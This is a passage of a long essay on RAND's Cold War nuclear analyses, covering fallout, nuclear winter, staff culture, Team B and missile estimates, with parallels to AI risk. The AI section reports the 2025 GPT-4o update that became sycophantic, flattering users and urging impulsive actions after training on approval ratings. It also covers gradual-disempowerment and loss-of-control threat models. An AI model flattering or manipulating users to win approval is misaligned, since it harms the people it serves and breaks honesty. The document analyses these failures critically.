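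One of RAND's safety margins turned out not to exist. RAND had called its figure for strontium in the soil pessimistic because the better value might be up to twenty times higher. In a preface written about three years later, it said the figure was evidently too high, which meant the danger began at fewer megatons. New measurements of strontium-90 had the opposite effect, because they implied that it took two megatons, not one, to leave a millicurie per square mile. Libby's revised limit was lower than the report's.

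RAND was unusually open about what it had left out. Its report listed several problems that it did not discuss "for lack of data", including what would happen to the debris in the oceans and how the decline of one species would affect other forms of life. RAND also proposed getting better data by looking for strontium-90 in soil, water and living things, since weapons tests had already scattered several kilograms of it around the world. The sampling programme that followed soon produced figures good enough to correct RAND's own. RAND was premature in describing the 25,000-megaton margin as "comfortably large", but it had shown how scientists could check a harm that nobody had been able to measure.

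### Dust, smoke and the climate

The Sunshine report also mentioned that explosions might throw enough particles into the air to reduce sunlight and affect the weather. Participants at RAND's conference suggested comparing this with volcanic eruptions such as Krakatoa. RAND returned to the subject in a 1966 memorandum, Batten's *The effects of nuclear war on the weather and climate*. RAND therefore did consider the climate, but its bomber studies measured destruction in aircraft and cities, which left out any change in the weather.

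For years, discussion of nuclear war's effect on climate was mostly about dust. In 1975 the US arms control agency examined this effect in Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*. It noted that a large hurricane may have the power of a million hydrogen bombs, but that a bomb's energy is far more concentrated. Comparing total energy was therefore not enough to rule out environmental harm.

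The argument changed when scientists considered smoke, which Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to in 1982. In December 1983 Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan published a paper in *Science* on what they called nuclear winter. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL, 2024) summarises their finding that soot from fires could rise into the stratosphere and sharply lower temperatures over much of the earth for months. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) complained that a paid publicity campaign had started before the paper came out. That was a fair criticism of how the scientists presented their work, but it was irrelevant to whether soot would block sunlight.

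RAND had both parts of the idea thirty years earlier. Brodie, Hitch and Plesset expected firestorms in 1952, and in 1953 the Sunshine report considered particles that block sunlight. But its list of possible effects compared bombs with volcanoes and did not mention smoke from burning cities. Military planners were even less likely to make the connection, because they did not calculate fires and so had no figure for the smoke. Calling this a RAND blind spot would be harsh, since hardly anyone else saw it either, and nobody could have calculated the cooling with the climate models of the 1950s.

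RAND's *Nuclear winter*, a later paper on American and Soviet strategy, discussed the possibility that a war of 100 megatons would be nearly as bad for the climate as one of 5,000. It called it regrettable that the issue had become political, and correctly predicted that further research would produce both confirmations and contradictions. According to Johns Hopkins APL (2023), scientists now accept the basic process, but studies still differ on how severe the cooling would be. Much depends on what surrounds each explosion and how much smoke rises high enough to stay aloft.

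The range remains wide because the uncertainties multiply. Suppose the amount of fuel that burns, the share of it that becomes soot and the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere could each be half or double the best guess. The quantity of soot in the stratosphere could then be anything from one-eighth of the best guess to eight times as much. The National Academies' *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions* similarly concluded that the complexity of the problem "precludes detailed quantitative prediction", but the Academies still examined the danger with the models they had. Johns Hopkins APL found that nuclear winter had little or no influence on American nuclear strategy, which is close to planning as if a nuclear war would cause no cooling.

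### A ChatGPT update that scored well

AI companies can make the same mistake if their data measure something other than the harm. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

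OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reinforcement learning stage of training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its own rules for the model discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the model on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

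The user ratings were worse than uninformative, because people enjoy flattery and a model could score higher by being more sycophantic. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether the model was good for them. The testers' impressions were vague, but they at least concerned that question.

OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and on Monday 28 April began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. It said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good. It promised a trial phase for volunteers and fuller notes on known limitations as well.

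The promise to let unquantified evidence stop a release addresses the core of the failure. It will also be the hardest promise to keep, because someone will have to delay a popular product based on a feeling. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to compare OpenAI's statements on sycophancy with its actions, after a news report about people whose conversations with chatbots had sent them "spiraling".

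OpenAI corrected its mistake within days because millions of people could see what the model was doing and complain. American war planners, who had no nuclear war to observe, left fire out of their damage estimates for decades. User complaints can correct only harms that users notice quickly and dislike.

### The gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling, a harm that people might neither notice nor dislike until late.

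Their argument starts from why economies and governments serve people tolerably well. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another is that these systems need human work. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' labour has to keep them reasonably productive and cooperative. If AI did most of the work, the government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies would hand decisions to AI because competitors that did so were faster and cheaper, and countries would do the same for fear of falling behind. People could lose influence in this way even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

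Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy government to repair a damaged economy may only move the problem. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them, they depend on the state instead of employers, just as the state stops depending on them. In the milder version, people are richer than today but matter less. In the extreme version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

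This scenario depends largely on whether people keep political influence only because the state needs them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on income from natural resources, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway complicates their argument because it grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, so its example may be more encouraging for countries that start with good institutions than for others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weakness in gradual scenarios of this kind, their assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while most work still needed people, the loss of influence would stop too, because the state would still need them.

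### Attempts to measure it

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of legislation. They admit that many of the systems being measured have no external reference point. More AI-written books could mean that people have lost influence over culture, or that more people can write the book they had in mind. Laws were also getting more complicated long before AI, so a further increase might not be due to AI.

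Researchers have made more progress measuring harms to individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed large numbers of real conversations with AI assistants. It found users treating the AI as an authority and apparently following its scripts for personal decisions word for word. Signs of potential disempowerment became more common over time in user feedback data, though the researchers could not say why. They studied individuals partly because that was tractable, but a society could lose control of its economy even if every citizen's conversations with AI remained sensible.

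*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal index for one person who takes advice from an AI:

*Disempowerment* = *value attainable alone* − *expected value with the adviser*

The index measures both values against the person's original goals. If someone could have achieved 70 on her own and can expect 60 after years of relying on the adviser, her disempowerment is 10. The paper does not address cases in which the adviser changes what she wants, but leaves them for future work. Those cases may be more worrying, and they are harder to measure because she would report being satisfied.

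Measuring humanity's influence also requires political choices. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human influence, to 1, for strong influence, but acknowledges that someone must first judge which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. It also separates how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. A low score today may be reversible, and a loss may already be becoming permanent even when the score is high. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control of military systems might also shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before it was gone.

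### Should it be a company threshold?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that several companies' safety policies already address loss of control. There is a good case against adding a threshold for gradual disempowerment, however. Company thresholds apply to one model at a time, but *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that no single system or event causes a gradual loss of control. It concludes that much of the remedy lies in how society adopts AI and whether people's economic needs are met.

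Suppose people make 80 per cent of important business decisions, and each new model from any company lowers that share by one percentage point. A rule that blocks only models that lower it by more than two points would allow every release, and after fifty releases people would make 30 per cent of those decisions. A stricter rule would penalise the next company to release a model for a change that its customers and competitors had mostly caused. It would also give AI companies the strange job of deciding how much influence the public should have.

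These are reasons not to make gradual disempowerment a condition for releasing a model, but not reasons to leave it out of the analysis. A company that omits it from its framework should say so as plainly as RAND did about the oceans. AI companies also have evidence that outsiders lack, such as how often customers let a model spend money or make decisions without review. No single company could interpret these figures, but a government statistics office could combine them across the industry and publish the trend. Project Sunshine similarly began sampling soil before anyone knew what level of strontium was safe.

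## Shared convictions and dissent among the staff

RAND's analysts argued about many questions, including whether to start a nuclear war. Schutte describes evenings in 1949 and 1950 at the house of John Williams, head of the mathematics division, where guests played Kriegspiel, a form of chess with the opponent's pieces hidden, and debated whether to attack the Soviet Union before it built up an atomic stockpile. Yet by Daniel Ellsberg's account, the staff of the late 1950s hardly questioned whether Soviet leaders were seeking the ability to strike first.

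### Working at RAND around 1959

Ellsberg spent the summer of 1958 at RAND and joined permanently the next year. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalled working seventy-hour weeks that first summer, reading secret studies late into the night. The building's lights stayed on because people came and went at all hours, and at lunch the staff talked only about work. They believed they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or even the president, and Ellsberg called this "an enlivening burden".

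Ellsberg went to one of his first meetings to take notes, but he offered an opinion. Herman Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong." Ellsberg was delighted, because his friends at university had argued like that, and he felt he had found a home.

Almost none of the professionals with security clearances were women. The exceptions he remembered included Roberta Wohlstetter and the China analyst Alice Hsieh. At dinner parties, men gathered in corners to exchange secrets in low voices, and after the meal their wives left the room so the men could talk freely.

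Ellsberg and another young economist, Alain Enthoven, turned down RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect, though Ellsberg lived to 92. Their decision is good evidence that they believed in the danger, but it isn't evidence that they were right.

Ellsberg was looking back after decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons, and may have made the atmosphere more dramatic than it was. But Schutte, who interviewed the much less repentant Andrew Marshall, also describes an intense place that gave its staff unusual freedom and treated them very well. RAND offered Marshall 50 per cent more than his next best offer, and employees flew first class. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in American Heritage, also describes "self-importance", and argues that isolation and a sense of mission encouraged the idea that the "RAND way" was the only legitimate way of thinking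 about the bomb.

### Who joined and what they had time to ask

An organisation with a mission attracts people who already believe in it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 qualified people think a surprise attack is the country's most urgent problem. If half of them apply for a job studying it, but only one in twenty of the others do, the organisation gets 100 applications from believers and 40 from everyone else, so believers make up 71 per cent of applicants but only 20 per cent of qualified people. A new recruit therefore learns very little about the danger from finding that most of his colleagues agree with him.

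Urgency also affects which questions people study. An analyst who expects the worst danger within three years has good reason to study how fast bomber crews can take off, since he can answer that in time to help. Finding out what Soviet leaders want could take much longer and might never produce a firm answer. But if nearly every analyst makes the same choice, hardly anyone studies Soviet aims.

RAND employed social scientists who could have studied Soviet intentions. But its social science department was in Washington, while the economists and most of the bomber analysts were in California. Schutte writes that this distance kept the social scientists out of many major studies and led to distrust. He also counts no more than 25 military strategists among several hundred scientists, most of them in their late twenties when they started. In such a small group, a young analyst could win respect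 by finding an error in a colleague's calculation. Asking why the Soviet Union would attack at all was less rewarding, because nobody could prove the answer.

The strategists did not think of themselves as conformists, and they did disagree with prevailing views outside their group. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, for example, Wohlstetter (1958) complained that the shock of Sputnik had almost worn off and that Western defence policy was slipping back to its old assumptions. But a group that holds a minority view in its country can still have few dissenters among its own members.

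### How a fierce debate can miss its premise

Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, pointed out in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (1955) that a study with ten variables, each of which can take four values, has over a million cases to calculate. Analysts have to leave most of them out, and they decide which ones "for the most part by sheer judgment". Hitch thought most failed analyses probably failed at this step. Analysts who share a conviction are likely to leave out the same things and so miss the gaps in each other's work.

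Hitch also warned against relying on best guesses. If an analyst makes ten guesses, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about half of one per cent. He listed uncertainties that analysts should consider, including whether there would be a war and who the enemy would be. RAND's method therefore allowed its analysts to question Soviet intentions, but they seldom did so in the bomber studies.

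A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

*Expected loss* = *chance that the enemy attacks* × *damage if he does*

As an invented example, suppose two analysts argue for months over whether an attack would destroy 60 or 86 per cent of SAC's bombers. The higher figure raises the expected loss by less than half. But if the yearly chance of an attack could be anywhere from one in ten to one in ten thousand, the expected loss could vary a thousandfold. The analysts could disagree carefully, honestly and sharply about the damage and still leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

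RAND later recognised a related weakness. *The Analysis of Force Policy and Posture Interactions*, a chapter in its 1968 handbook, notes that computer models quite often gave the opponent fixed forces that did not respond to American ones. RAND had developed a game called SAFE to correct this. A Red team and a Blue team built their forces over ten simulated years, with uncertain costs and incomplete intelligence about each other. But a third team, Control, gave each side its national policy before play began. The players could learn how a Soviet Union with given aims might respond to American weapons, but those aims were still an assumption.

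Ellsberg wrote that learning the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs "virtually demolished" the premise that it was pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. He may have overstated this, since a cautious government can have large ambitions. But if a missile count could change his mind so much, the premise could be tested against evidence. RAND could have asked in 1958 what forces a Soviet government would build if it did not plan to strike first, and which signs would distinguish it from one that did.

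### Dissent inside RAND

Some of the sharpest criticism of RAND's methods came from its own staff. In *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, Alchian and Kessel (1954) warned that systems analyses might "do more harm than good" in decisions about aircraft unless conditions changed. Theirs was an internal working paper, so RAND's clients were less likely to see it than the studies it criticised.

Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann wrote a list called "Ten Common Pitfalls", which they admitted in *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (1957) had begun as a "diatribe" against certain common practices. They softened it in the interest of "fair play, manners, and justice" and removed all the classified and personal examples, but regretted the "slightly saccharine flavor" that resulted. Not naming colleagues' studies makes such a list easier for them to accept, but it also makes it easier for each reader to assume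 that the errors are someone else's.

The most relevant danger Kahn and Mann discussed is "modelism", the habit of becoming more interested in a model than in what it represents. Kahn and Marshall had talked about this for years, and according to Schutte they divided people into the "model-oriented" and the "reality-oriented". Kahn and Mann also warned that an analysis may at worst be an "extensive and misleading rationalization of a prejudged position". An outsider can catch this only if the analyst shows his reasoning instead of hiding it behind charts and technical language.

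Other RAND writers made similar points. *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) stressed that the question matters more than the model, and Quade's *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis* (1966) included the analyst's own bias among the dangers. After founding the Hudson Institute, Kahn returned to the subject with Wiener in *Ways To Go Wrong*. Their list begins with criteria that are too narrow, often because the people deciding are parochial or self-interested. This criticism fits the bomber studies, which measured how many aircraft would survive an attack far more carefully than they examined how likely an attack was.

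RAND tolerated Kahn and Mann's criticism. Kahn and Mann prepared much of this material for a week-long course that taught Air Force audiences to be more critical of systems analyses. They credited Wohlstetter and Marshall as being, in a creative sense, co-authors of the pitfalls list, and thanked Bernard Brodie for detailed criticism of almost every idea in the report. They liked "Nine Helpful Hints", a parody by their colleague Harvey Lynn, so much that they planned to put it in their book. But Wohlstetter could help write a list of technical errors without doubting that the Soviet Union might attack.

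### Brodie and Wohlstetter

Brodie disagreed more fundamentally. In his 1959 book on strategy, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2018), he agreed with Wohlstetter that deterrence required a retaliatory force that could survive an attack. But he admitted that such a force was likely to be "also a good first-strike force", so Soviet leaders might reasonably fear it. He favoured measures to reduce the danger of surprise attack on both sides.

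Brodie later rejected Wohlstetter's premise more openly, writing in the 1970s that the balance of terror was not delicate. He also made fun of defence analysts who introduced an unlikely attack with the words "It is conceivable that". Any attack an analyst has thought of is conceivable, so the phrase gives no indication of whether a government would launch it. Even so, a passage that AbeBooks reproduces, apparently from one of Brodie's later essays, still recommends reducing the share of American forces that an enemy could be confident of destroying by surprise.

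Wohlstetter could reply that protecting the bombers was cheap enough to be worthwhile even if an attack was unlikely. Brodie's objection matters more for expensive or risky measures, such as buying large numbers of missiles or keeping loaded bombers in the air.

RAND fired Wohlstetter in 1963, while Brodie stayed until 1966, when he left for the University of California. Their careers therefore don't fit a simple pattern of punished dissent. But Enthoven and other analysts who shared much of Wohlstetter's approach had gained power in Washington. The Atlantic's 1963 article *The Rand Corporation and Our Policy Makers* reported that Robert McNamara had put RAND researchers and supporters into top Pentagon posts. Brodie had much less influence on policy.

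### Rapoport, Green and a reply

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist at the University of Michigan, was one of two academics who attacked the strategists from outside. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), he argued that they asked how to prevail in a conflict without asking whether the two sides had to be enemies. He pointed to the prisoner's dilemma, where self-interested reasoning leaves both players worse off. He also objected to assigning probabilities to events such as nuclear war, because there is no record of past cases from which to calculate them.

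The political scientist Philip Green made a different complaint in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, published in the magazine *Dissent* the same year. He thought readers might accept Kahn's assumptions as data if they seemed reasonable, but he found hardly any reason to adopt them. He accused Thomas Schelling of gradually moving from academic theory to policy advice, until he treated alternatives such as complete disarmament with disdain. Green quoted Schelling's remark that theory and application "have never been separate" in his thinking.

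Wohlstetter replied in his 1964 essay "Sin and Games in America" that the critics had greatly exaggerated how far strategists relied on game theory, the mathematics of conflict behind the prisoner's dilemma. RAND's earlier work supports him. Hitch had written in 1955 that military planners were almost never in a game where one side's gain equals the other's loss, and that the theory for other kinds of game was not yet satisfactory. The base study rested on distances, costs and numbers of aircraft. Schelling could also point to the arms control book he co-wrote in 1961, although arms control falls well short of the complete disarmament Green had in mind.

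This is a good reply to the charge that strategists had reduced war to a game, but a poor one to Green, who mainly asked why anyone should accept their assumptions about the Soviet Union. Rapoport's argument about probability was weaker. A government that has decided whether to buy shelters has already judged how likely an attack is, and it is better to state that judgement than to hide it.

### A study of the AI safety community

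In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues asked similar questions about people who study the dangers of AI. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, borrows the idea of an "epistemic culture", the practices through which a group decides what counts as knowledge. They first traced three ideas that had brought several communities together: effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), existential risk (dangers that could destroy humanity or its future) and AI safety itself.

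They then examined how the community develops and passes on these ideas through career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that members had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. For example, a student might read a forecast on a forum, get career advice from the same community, and then win a prize for answering a question that its members already thought important.

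Ahmed and colleagues described this community in detail but did not examine comparable ones in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety researchers are more closed to outside ideas than, say, economists or researchers who study bias in AI. We also can't judge whether a belief is true from how it spreads. Medical students also learn from people who share their teachers' views, and most of what they learn is correct.

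Burrell and Metcalf (2024), introducing the journal issue in which the study appeared, wrote that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists seem to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science. This pressure could push in the opposite direction, because a company selling AI may welcome research that makes its product look safe. A researcher who depends on both the company and the safety community might find it hard to publish some alarming claims and some reassuring ones.

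### Newer evidence on recruitment, money and jobs

The field has grown quickly since then. Longterm Wiki's *Field Building and Community*, drawing on work by Stephen McAleese, estimates that it had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025 and had grown by 21 to 30 per cent a year since 2020. At 25 per cent a year, about half the field's workers would have joined within the previous three years, and more if some earlier workers had left. Recruitment on this scale gives a few training programmes and forums a lot of influence over what newcomers take for granted.

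The same page estimates philanthropic funding at $110–130 million a year in 2024. A large part of such funding has come from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. A dominant funder can support its critics, but researchers who doubt its priorities have few other places to apply for grants. RAND depended on the Air Force in a similar way, although AI safety researchers can also work for companies and governments.

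People also move between institutions, as they did in the 1960s. American Heritage's *Why Military Can't Get Figures Right* recounts how Enthoven went from RAND to the Pentagon with other young advisers, whom their opponents called the Whiz Kids. They made enemies, partly through a lack of tact, but contributed to important decisions on military spending. Jason Matheny went from government to RAND. According to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, he directed an intelligence research agency, founded a think tank at Georgetown University and led technology policy in the White House before becoming RAND's chief executive.

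Such moves bring expertise to places that need it and can also spread one set of assumptions across institutions that look independent. But people who leave an employer are freer to criticise it. Steven Adler and Miles Brundage, for example, raised concerns about company safety after leaving OpenAI.

How AI safety is defined affects whose objections count as dissent within the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to the field. They argue that this view conflicts with how researchers and organisations talk about AI safety, partly because many describe its goal in terms of catastrophes from future systems. Someone who studies unfair hiring software may think the field has its priorities wrong. If her work doesn't count as AI safety, her objection counts as outside criticism, and AI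 safety researchers will look more united in a survey that leaves her out.

### Open disagreement, and what similar habits prove

People in AI safety can fairly reply that they criticise themselves in public. Researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were asked what big mistakes their community had made, and their answers included being too insular, thinking too little for themselves and supporting the leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to avoid deferring to other people's opinions, which suggests he saw deference as a problem too. More recently, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argued that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk had avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

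Some of the disagreement is about basic premises, such as whether advanced AI is likely to scheme and how much it threatens human survival. RAND's bomber analysts had no comparable public argument about whether Soviet leaders wanted to attack.

Similar habits don't prove similar errors, either. Haydn Belfield, who warned about an imaginary AI race, noticed that many people who worry about AI share RAND's urgency, long hours and sense of mission, and he had heard the same remarks about pensions. But RAND's culture produced both the correct finding that SAC's bombers were badly protected and the mistaken belief that Soviet leaders were racing to be able to destroy them. Physicians in an epidemic also work long hours with a sense of mission. An outsider can use habits to decide where to look for an unexamined premise, but still has to examine the premise itself.

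However, open disagreement on a forum may not reach decision-makers. RAND had dissenters too, and the Air Force still planned around hundreds of Soviet missiles. Whether an organisation has ever changed a decision because of a critic is a better test than how many critics it has. Anthropic's public reversal on its cybersecurity incidents is encouraging, though it followed new evidence and not just disagreement.

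### Protection for employees who object

Employees who disagree in private may have good reasons to keep quiet. Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a 2024 interview, mentions a US State Department-commissioned report that found many people working in AI were worried about its safety. In spring 2024, OpenAI faced criticism for exit agreements under which departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they disparaged the company. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce those terms. RAND's analysts faced a harsher deterrent, because they could lose their clearances and be prosecuted for revealing secret information.

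Under California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, a company may not punish employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting it to the authorities. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. Other engineers have to rely mostly on general employment law, although they may be the first to notice a problem.

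This protection suits someone like Ellsberg in 1961, who knew a fact that his colleagues did not. It offers much less to someone like Brodie, who had no violation or secret to reveal but thought his colleagues overrated the chance of a surprise attack. He published his bluntest criticism of them after moving to a university.

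## Whether outside reviewers correct an institution's assumptions

Critics such as Bernard Brodie changed few minds inside RAND, and the Cold War record gives little reason to expect outsiders to do better. According to the Arms Control Association, President Eisenhower commissioned the Gaither report of 1957 to get a second opinion, but the report relied on the same inflated missile estimates that everyone else used. The best-known American experiment with outside review came in 1976, when the CIA let a panel of critics, known as Team B, examine its evidence on Soviet nuclear forces. By then, many people thought the estimates had become too low.

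### Albert Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

In 1974 Wohlstetter, by then at the University of Chicago, published "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" in *Foreign Policy*. He wanted to disprove the common belief that American officials always exaggerated Soviet forces. He compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that defence secretaries had given Congress, mostly in the 1960s, with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Each forecast was a range. By his count, the bottom of the range was never too high, the middle was too high twice, and the top was too high only nine times.

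He was right that officials had underestimated the build-up. The Soviet Union had only four launchers in 1961. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) lists 1,254 Soviet ICBMs for 1970, even without the oldest types.

But the 51 forecasts were not independent, because each year's forecast reused much of the previous year's reasoning. A single mistake, such as Robert McNamara's belief that Soviet leaders had given up trying to catch up, could make dozens of them wrong. The series also began after the missile gap had been disproved, so it left out the worst overestimates. Critics replying in *Foreign Policy*, including the political scientist Michael Nacht, objected that the number of launchers was a narrow measure of the competition.

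Wohlstetter had refuted the claim that American estimates were always too high, but he had not shown that the next one would be too low. The agencies were making the opposite mistake that same year. Podvig reports that their 1974 projections for the mid-1980s ran from about 7,000 to 14,000 warheads on Soviet ICBMs, while Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500. Analysts had underestimated launchers and were now overestimating warheads, so raising every estimate would have corrected some errors and made others worse.

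### Who sat on Team B

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advise the White House, wanted a second estimate to compete with the CIA's. William Colby, the CIA's director, resisted the idea in 1975. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976, and the CIA set up three outside panels, on Soviet air defence, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. "Team B" usually means the panel on objectives.

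Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. His four co-authors were Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency; John Vogt, a retired Air Force general; William Van Cleave of the University of Southern California; and Thomas Wolfe of RAND. Their five advisers were Paul Nitze, who had helped write the Gaither report; the former ambassadors Foy Kohler and Seymour Weiss; Jasper Welch, an Air Force general; and Paul Wolfowitz, an arms control official who had been Wohlstetter's doctoral student.

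Team B was therefore not a RAND panel, although one of its authors worked at RAND and Wohlstetter influenced it through Wolfowitz. Some of RAND's published work was also consistent with Team B's view. Lambeth (1975) argued in the RAND paper *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat* that the Soviet Union appeared close to being able to destroy America's Minuteman missiles in a first strike.

The organisers chose Team B's members because they took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did, as Team B stated in its report. The members' agreement is therefore no evidence that this view was correct. If experts were evenly divided on Soviet aims, ten picked at random would all take the darker view about once in 1,024 tries, whereas ten picked for holding that view would always agree.

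The outside reviewers had security clearances and about three months to study the secret evidence behind the estimates, while RAND's analysts had not even received the estimates after 1958. In November 1976 the reviewers debated their draft with the CIA's team, which included some quite junior analysts. By most accounts the CIA's team did badly, but this doesn't show that the reviewers were better informed about the Soviet Union, because having Nitze and Pipes on their panel made it better at debating.

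### What Team B claimed

The panel argued that the CIA had concentrated on counting weapons and had assumed that Soviet leaders shared American ideas about deterrence. It thought those leaders were seeking military superiority, were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and might expect to be well ahead within ten years.

Its treatment of submarine warfare was the weakest part. The panel had no evidence that the Soviet Union could find American submarines by any method other than sound, but it reasoned that Soviet researchers had spent so heavily on other methods that they might already have secretly put one into service. The Air Force had argued similarly in 1961, when it insisted that a failure to find missile bases proved very little. The panel's bomber forecast was easier to check. According to Anne Cahn's history of the episode, *Killing Détente* (1998), Team B expected about 500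 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the Soviet Union had 235.

The later interviews with Soviet officers supported the panel's claim about mirror-imaging but not its claim about winning a nuclear war. By then, the intelligence agencies had moved towards the panel's view. Podvig quotes an estimate from early 1978 that the Soviets aimed to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

In *America's Strategic Blunders* (2001), Willard Matthias, a former CIA estimator, describes the period as an assault on honest analysis and accuses hard-liners of setting out to destroy a nonpartisan estimating system that had served the country well. He was defending his own life's work, and he was wrong to claim that CIA analysts had been consistently correct in challenging the military. During the missile gap, the CIA was wrong by a wide margin and the Army and Navy were closer. But he was right that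 a panel of committed critics is a strange way to improve an estimate.

### The case for Team B

Pipes later defended the exercise as advocacy. Nobody expects a barrister to argue both sides, and the government already had the CIA's version. The agencies had recently underestimated Soviet missile numbers for most of a decade, and in 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending from 6–8 per cent of the economy to 11–13 per cent. A reader in 1976 therefore had good reason to want the strongest version of the gloomier case.

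The change in the spending estimate supported Team B less than it appeared to. The CIA had mostly found that Soviet weapons cost more to make, not that there were more of them, so the same forces now appeared to be a heavier burden on a less efficient economy.

The courtroom comparison is more persuasive, but a court hears from both sides and has a judge. No panel argued that the CIA was overstating the threat, although a "Team C" of people who doubted the threat would have cost very little. The officials who received the report also had no neutral way to settle the dispute. In 1978, the Senate Intelligence Committee similarly concluded that Team B had represented only one segment of opinion.

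### The window of vulnerability

In the late 1970s many American strategists feared a "window of vulnerability". They expected Soviet missiles to become accurate enough by the early 1980s to destroy most American missiles in their silos, while new American missiles would not arrive until later in the decade. Analysts commonly calculated that the Soviet Union could destroy about 90 per cent of the silos with 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs. Strategists also feared that the Soviet Union might use the threat of an attack to coerce the United States.

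The theory was American. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* observed in 1981 that "No Soviet authority can be cited to support it". The absence of a Soviet source isn't conclusive, since a government planning such a strike would be unlikely to publicise it. Podvig had much better evidence in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who advised on the defence industry and kept notes and copies of documents on missile programmes.

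The table compares American estimates of missile accuracy with the Soviet figures. Accuracy is again given as circular error probable (CEP), so a smaller number means a more accurate missile. The last two columns roughly illustrate what the difference meant.

| Missiles | Estimated CEP | CEP in Soviet records | Silos destroyed, by estimate | Silos destroyed, by records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First with several independently aimed warheads, as estimated in 1974 | 470 m | 650–700 m | 35% | 19% |
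| The same missiles, as estimated after Team B | 400 m | 650–700 m | 44% | 19% |
| Upgraded versions, tested from 1977 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m | 78% | 46% |

The illustration uses the formula from the shelter calculation, the middle of each range, and two warheads per silo:

*Chance of destroying a silo* = 1 − (1/2)^(2 × (*r* / CEP)²)

The calculation assumes that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 260 metres of it. That distance was chosen because it roughly reproduces the agencies' 1981 estimate that two warheads would destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the silos. With the recorded accuracy, the same attack on 1,000 silos would leave about 540 missiles instead of 220, not counting American submarines and bombers.

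The agencies already overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Team B led them to raise that estimate further after 1976. Podvig doesn't consider that revision very important in itself. The agencies made a larger error after the Soviet Union began testing upgraded missiles in October 1977, when American analysts apparently mistook them for a new generation they had not expected until the 1980s. Team B didn't make that mistake, but it had just pressed the agencies to take the threat more seriously, which can't have made them more cautious.

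The agencies also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos. Some American estimates put it at 5,000 pounds per square inch or far higher, but the strongest silos could withstand only 1,500, and about 40 per cent were much weaker. Together with overestimates of Soviet missile accuracy, this made it look as if many Soviet missiles would survive an American first strike, while almost no American missiles would survive a Soviet one.

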